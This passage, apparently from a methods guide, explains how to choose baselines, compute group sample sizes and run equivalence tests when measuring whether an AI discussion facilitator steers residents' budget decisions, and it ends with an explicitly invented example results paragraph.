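Step 4 is open to dispute. Freedland and colleagues warn that a second comparison arm "can cause more problems than it solves", and would rather see one question answered well than several answered poorly. The US Food and Drug Administration's guidance, *E 10 Choice of Control Group and Related Issues in Clinical Trials* (2001), describes multiple controls as often possible and advantageous. For steering, the second baseline seems worth adding, because people disagree about what a neutral facilitator would be, and because a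 comparison with officers alone can't reveal a bias that the AI shares with them. The warning from Freedland and colleagues is still a good reason to decide which comparison takes priority and to give that one enough groups, even if the second has to be rougher.

Step 5 is easiest to follow in a laboratory. Li and colleagues gave all three arms the same short primer on a policy. Their first questionnaire asked only for an opinion on the policy, because further questions might have prompted reflection in the arms that were supposed to have none.

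But making the conditions equal can change the question a study answers. Freedland and colleagues imagine a trial of a six-session treatment against a ten-session one. If researchers stretched the first or shortened the second, the trial would no longer compare the treatments patients would actually receive. Similarly, if officers' meetings last an hour and the AI's last half an hour, the council should keep those lengths when choosing between the two services, but match them if it wants to measure the effect of the AI's messages.

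The officers themselves will vary. *Defining usual care comparators when designing pragmatic trials of complex health interventions* (Turner, Huntley and colleagues, 2024) describes the same problem in medicine, where usual care differs between practitioners and sites and over time. Standardising usual care makes the comparison arm more consistent but less like real practice. For this decision, the council should probably let officers work as they normally do and record what they did. Medical researchers often leave out that record. *Selection and reporting of usual care comparators when designing primary care trials* (Dawson, Turner and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 83 trial protocols and found that descriptions of usual care varied greatly in detail. *Control intervention design for preclinical and clinical trials*, a paper by stroke researchers, recommends describing the comparison arm both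 as planned and as delivered.

### Baselines for three users

| User | What would happen without the AI | Primary baseline | Second baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| A city replacing paid facilitators | The facilitators would run the meetings | The city's own facilitators, working as usual | Discussion without a facilitator |
| A workplace with no facilitator | Staff would talk among themselves | Discussion without a facilitator, with staff using their own AI tools as usual | The same AI with a random draw of framings |
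| An auditor looking for political bias | People would discuss the same materials without AI | Discussion of vetted briefing materials without AI | The same AI with framings that both sides nominate, drawn at random |

If the city is likely to cut the facilitators' budget anyway, the second baseline matters more to it, because the city's meetings would then have nobody in charge.

For the workplace, the primary baseline is how discussions already happen there. The second baseline, a random draw of framings, responds to a risk that Parisi and colleagues mention, that a facilitator's behaviour could shift towards satisfying whoever organises the discussion. A manager who sets up the AI may word the question in a way that favours one option, and comparing it with randomly drawn framings would show how much that wording matters. This second baseline needs no extra staff, because the same software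 runs both arms.

The auditor isn't deciding whether to adopt anything, so step 2 requires imagining an alternative. The natural one is the same discussion with the same materials but without the AI. Framings can't be the primary baseline here, because any slant the AI shows under all of them cancels out when they are compared.

An auditor also has to be careful about direction. Suppose an AI has no political lean but makes people 4 points more likely to agree with any proposal they discuss. If eight of the auditor's ten proposals are left-wing and two are right-wing, the average shift to the left is

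$$\frac{8 \times 4 - 2 \times 4}{10} = 2.4 \text{ points}$$

With five proposals from each side, it is zero. The auditor should therefore balance the list and record which answer counts as left-wing before any group meets.

### How many groups a study needs

Parisi and colleagues show how to work this out for a paired design, in which every group goes through every condition. The number of groups is

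$$G = \frac{(z_{1-\alpha^*/2} + z_{1-\beta})^2}{d^2}$$

rounded up. Here $\alpha^*$ is the significance threshold for each comparison, $1-\beta$ is the power (the chance of detecting a real effect), and each $z$ is the matching value from the normal distribution. The effect size $d$ is the average difference between two conditions divided by the standard deviation of that difference across groups.

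They compared two facilitators with no facilitator, so they split the usual 5% threshold in two, giving 0.025 for each comparison. They wanted 80% power to detect a difference in agreement of $d = 0.19$. The two $z$ values are 2.241 and 0.842, which gives

$$\frac{(2.241 + 0.842)^2}{0.19^2} \approx 263.3$$

or 264 groups. They recruited 796 people, enough for 265 groups of three, but only 225 groups finished, because they excluded a whole group if anyone dropped out. With 225 groups, the smallest effect they had an 80% chance of detecting was about 0.21, slightly larger than planned.

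A study with three baselines has to divide its significance threshold by three, so it needs more groups to detect the same effect. It needs even more if each group goes through only one condition.

| Design | Threshold for each comparison | Effect size $d$ | Groups needed for 80% power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Charity study as planned (paired) | 0.05/2 | 0.19 | 264 |
| Charity study as completed (paired) | 0.05/2 | 0.21 | 225 |
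| AI and three baselines, paired | 0.05/3 | 0.20 | 262 |
| AI and three baselines, separate arms | 0.05/3 | 0.20 | 524 in each of four arms, or 2,096 |

If 15% of groups drop out, as in the charity study, the paired design with three baselines has to start with about 310 groups.

The paired design's smaller sample size can mislead because its $d$ is defined differently. The paired version divides the mean difference by the standard deviation of the within-group differences, while the version for separate arms divides it by the standard deviation of the outcome. The two are equal only if a group's results in two conditions have a correlation of 0.5. If the results are uncorrelated, the paired design needs 524 groups to detect the same difference in points, and each group must complete all four conditions.

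Pairing also sometimes doesn't help measure steering at all. The same five residents can't sensibly divide the same £10,000 four times, and the charity study's results for any one charity come from separate sets of about 75 groups. With so few groups, the smallest effect researchers would have an 80% chance of detecting is about $d = 0.5$. A study large enough to measure agreement may therefore be much too small to measure what groups agree on.

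If the youth centre's share varies between groups with a standard deviation of 12 points, $d = 0.2$ is 2.4 points, or £240 out of £10,000. The invented AI's effect relative to officers is smaller, at 2 points, and detecting it with two baselines would take about 685 groups in each arm.

Even 685 may not be enough, because the formula assumes that groups are independent, and groups with the same officer aren't. If officers differ with a standard deviation of 6 points, as in the earlier example, 500 meetings run by 20 officers are only as informative about the average officer as 86 meetings with a different officer each. A researcher who wants to generalise to other officers should recruit more officers before adding more meetings. This matters less for a city that tests all of its own facilitators, because they are the people the AI would replace.

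### Why "no significant difference" doesn't show neutrality

A small study can easily find no significant difference even when the AI steers groups, so that result doesn't show that the AI is neutral. Suppose a developer compares 30 groups that use its AI with 30 that have no facilitator. The AI's groups give the youth centre 1 point more on average, which isn't statistically significant, and the developer announces that the AI is neutral. With a standard deviation of 12 points, the 95% confidence interval runs from about −5 to +7, so the data are compatible with quite strong steering in either direction. If the true effect were 5 points, a study of this size would miss it nearly two thirds of the time.

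This mistake is common. Lakens (2017), in *Equivalence Tests*, found the words "no effect" in 108 articles in one psychology journal, and in almost all of them the claim rested on a non-significant result. No test can show that an effect is exactly zero, but researchers can show that it is too small to matter. They choose an equivalence margin, the largest effect they would be willing to ignore, and then test whether the data rule out anything larger in either direction. In practice, they check whether the whole 90% confidence interval lies inside the margin. (It is 90% rather than 95% because the procedure consists of two one-sided tests at 5% each.)

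With a margin of 2.4 points either way, an AI whose interval runs from −1 to +2 passes, and the developer's AI doesn't. An AI can also pass when its effect is statistically significant. If a very large study puts the effect between 0.5 and 1.5 points, the AI does steer groups, but by less than the council cares about.

For a margin of $d = 0.2$ and 80% power, the table in Lakens gives 429 groups in each arm, assuming that the true effect is zero. Halving the margin to 0.1 raises this to 1,713. These figures are for a single baseline, and passing the test against one baseline does not show whether the facilitator would pass against the others.

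The choice of margin matters as much as the choice of baseline. Lakens suggests that researchers with no theoretical or practical reason to prefer one margin should use the smallest effect they have the resources to detect. That may be reasonable in basic psychology, but it is a poor rule for an audit because a smaller study gets a wider margin. With 100 groups in each arm, the margin would be about 0.41, or 5 points of the youth centre's share, and the invented AI's entire effect relative to unaided groups would be on the borderline of counting as negligible. The council should instead base the margin on how much money it would mind the AI shifting across all its meetings.

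A narrow interval around zero can still mislead if nothing could have changed the outcome. The study then lacks what the FDA's guidance calls assay sensitivity, a trial's ability to tell an effective treatment from an ineffective one. Two drugs will look equally good in a trial where neither works. Similarly, if the leaflet largely determines a 45% share, every facilitator will look neutral. The council could check this with a small extra arm in which facilitators openly argue for the youth centre, as some did at Yale. If even those facilitators don't change the split, the AI's lack of effect isn't evidence that it is neutral.

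### Errors that change the verdict

Choosing the baseline after seeing the results lets researchers pick the comparison that suits them. The invented AI's developer would like to report −2 points relative to officers, and a critic would like to report +5 relative to unaided groups. Either can do so honestly if they committed to that baseline beforehand. Choosing afterwards also makes false positives more likely. If an AI has no effect relative to any of three baselines, the chance that at least one comparison will be significant at the 5% level is roughly one in eight. The usual signs of a late choice are a baseline with no stated reason or an arm that appears in the methods but not in the results. Registering the plan in advance, which *Evaluation Cards* (2026) recommends, lets readers check whether the researchers kept to it. Li and colleagues avoided the problem by planning all three comparisons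 between their arms and reporting each p-value with and without a correction for multiple tests.

The FDA's guidance warns that a drug can look inferior because the researchers gave too low a dose of it. Human facilitation can likewise look inferior if the facilitator is an untrained person with a page of instructions. One reason to suspect this is that the human arm gets about the same results as the arm with no facilitator. Readers may also struggle to find out how the human arm worked, because reports on AI often leave this out. *HumanVQA* (2026) audited 101 reports on tests of AI vision. Of the 49 with a human baseline, only one stated a time limit for the people taking the test. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of dangerous chemical and biological capabilities, asks for the number of people in a human baseline, their qualifications, how the researchers recruited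 them and how their test differed from the AI's. A study of facilitators could report the same details, plus the facilitators' hours of training and pay.

**Unequal procedures.** If groups with the AI facilitator get a leaflet or ten extra minutes that the others don't, the measured effect includes the effect of that addition. Side-by-side timelines for the arms make such differences obvious. Uneven dropout is a subtler sign, since people are more likely to leave a tedious or confusing procedure. Li and colleagues recruited 1,465 people and analysed 1,173, but found no significant difference in dropout between their arms.

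### Another AI as the control

*Consensus or Diversity?* (Xia, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested an AI that brings missing points of view into a discussion. The AI compares the chat with a set of personas, built from a Dutch survey of more than 12,000 people, and picks one that nobody in the group seems to represent. It then introduces this persona and raises counterarguments from its perspective. The control was another AI, which summarised the discussion and looked for common ground. Four groups of four master's students used each AI once, on different climate policies.

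Most groups became more moderate with the persona AI, while two of the four became more extreme with the summarising AI. Xia and colleagues conclude that the persona AI can reduce polarisation and that the summarising AI risks increasing it. They studied only four groups and rightly call their findings descriptive rather than conclusive. But even with many more groups, the study couldn't have supported these conclusions, because no group talked without an AI for comparison.

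Suppose opinions became 0.2 points more moderate on average with the persona AI and 0.3 points more extreme with the summarising one. Both AIs reduce polarisation if unaided groups would have become 0.6 points more extreme, but both increase it if unaided groups would have become 0.4 points more moderate. The difference between the AIs is 0.5 points in both cases. Like-minded groups often become more extreme without an AI, so the summarising AI may have failed to prevent the shift rather than caused it.

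A comparison between two AIs measures the difference between their designs, which is what a buyer needs when choosing between two products. Liu and colleagues found that a facilitator that wrote its own rules posted about 25% fewer messages than facilitators with human-written prompts, and that its groups reported less friction. But both kinds of facilitator ran on the same model, so the comparison would not show any lean that comes from the model.

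### Old results and new models

Alsobay and colleagues tested GPT-4o, and the charity study's main results come from Gemini 2.5 Flash. Neither model is a safe guide to how the models of late 2026 behave. The best evidence for caution comes from the smaller charity study, in which Parisi and colleagues gave the same prompt to three models of about the same age. Claude 4.5 Haiku posted an average of 2 messages per five-minute chat, GPT-5 mini posted 5.1, and Gemini 2.5 Flash posted 6.1. If steering comes from repeating people's proposals, a model that posts three times as often has many more chances to steer the group.

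No one can predict which way a newer model would differ. It might be better at detecting that it keeps repeating an unusual split, or it might write more persuasive summaries. If a report gives only a product's name, without the model version, date or prompt, readers can't tell whether the result still applies.

Repeating the whole experiment for every new model would be expensive, and here a comparison between AIs is useful. If researchers randomly assign new groups to the old model or the new one, they can update the old effect:

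$$D_b(\text{new}) = D_b(\text{old}) + \big(E[Y(\text{new})] - E[Y(\text{old})]\big)$$

If the old AI's effect was +5 points and the new AI's groups give the youth centre 3 points less than the old AI's groups do, the new AI's effect is +2 points. This estimate combines the errors in both of those figures, so if each has a margin of error of 1.5 points, the result has a margin of about 2.1.

The shortcut also assumes that the baseline has stayed the same, which becomes less likely as people bring more of their own AI to meetings. And the old model must still be available. Xia and colleagues used DeepSeek-V4 partly because its weights are public, so they can keep running the same version whatever its developer changes later.

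### A model results paragraph

The study below is invented. It uses the same averages as the earlier examples, and its two baselines disagree about the AI.

> In September 2026, 1,500 groups of five residents read the same leaflet, talked for 30 minutes in the same text chat and divided £10,000 between a youth centre and a park. We randomly assigned groups to an AI facilitator, one of 20 officers drawn at random from councils nationwide, or no facilitator. In each condition 500 groups finished, and another 29, 34 and 27 respectively dropped out. Residents knew whether an AI or an officer was facilitating. Our registered plan named officers as the primary baseline, because councils would use the AI in their place, and the youth centre's share as the outcome. That share averaged 45% with the AI, 47% with officers and 40% with no facilitator. Relative to officers, the AI's effect was −2 percentage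 points (97.5% confidence interval −5.7 to +1.7). This effect is not statistically significant, but we can't conclude that the AI and officers are equivalent, because the 90% interval (−4.6 to +0.6) extends beyond our margin of 3 points. Relative to no facilitator, the AI's effect was +5 points (97.5% interval +3.3 to +6.7). The two effects differ because officers also raised the youth centre's share, by 7 points. A council that replaces its officers with this AI may see little change or a somewhat smaller share for the youth centre. A council that introduces it where meetings have no facilitator should expect the youth centre to gain about £500 per group. Neither comparison shows which split is fairer. The results apply to the model version and prompt in the appendix.
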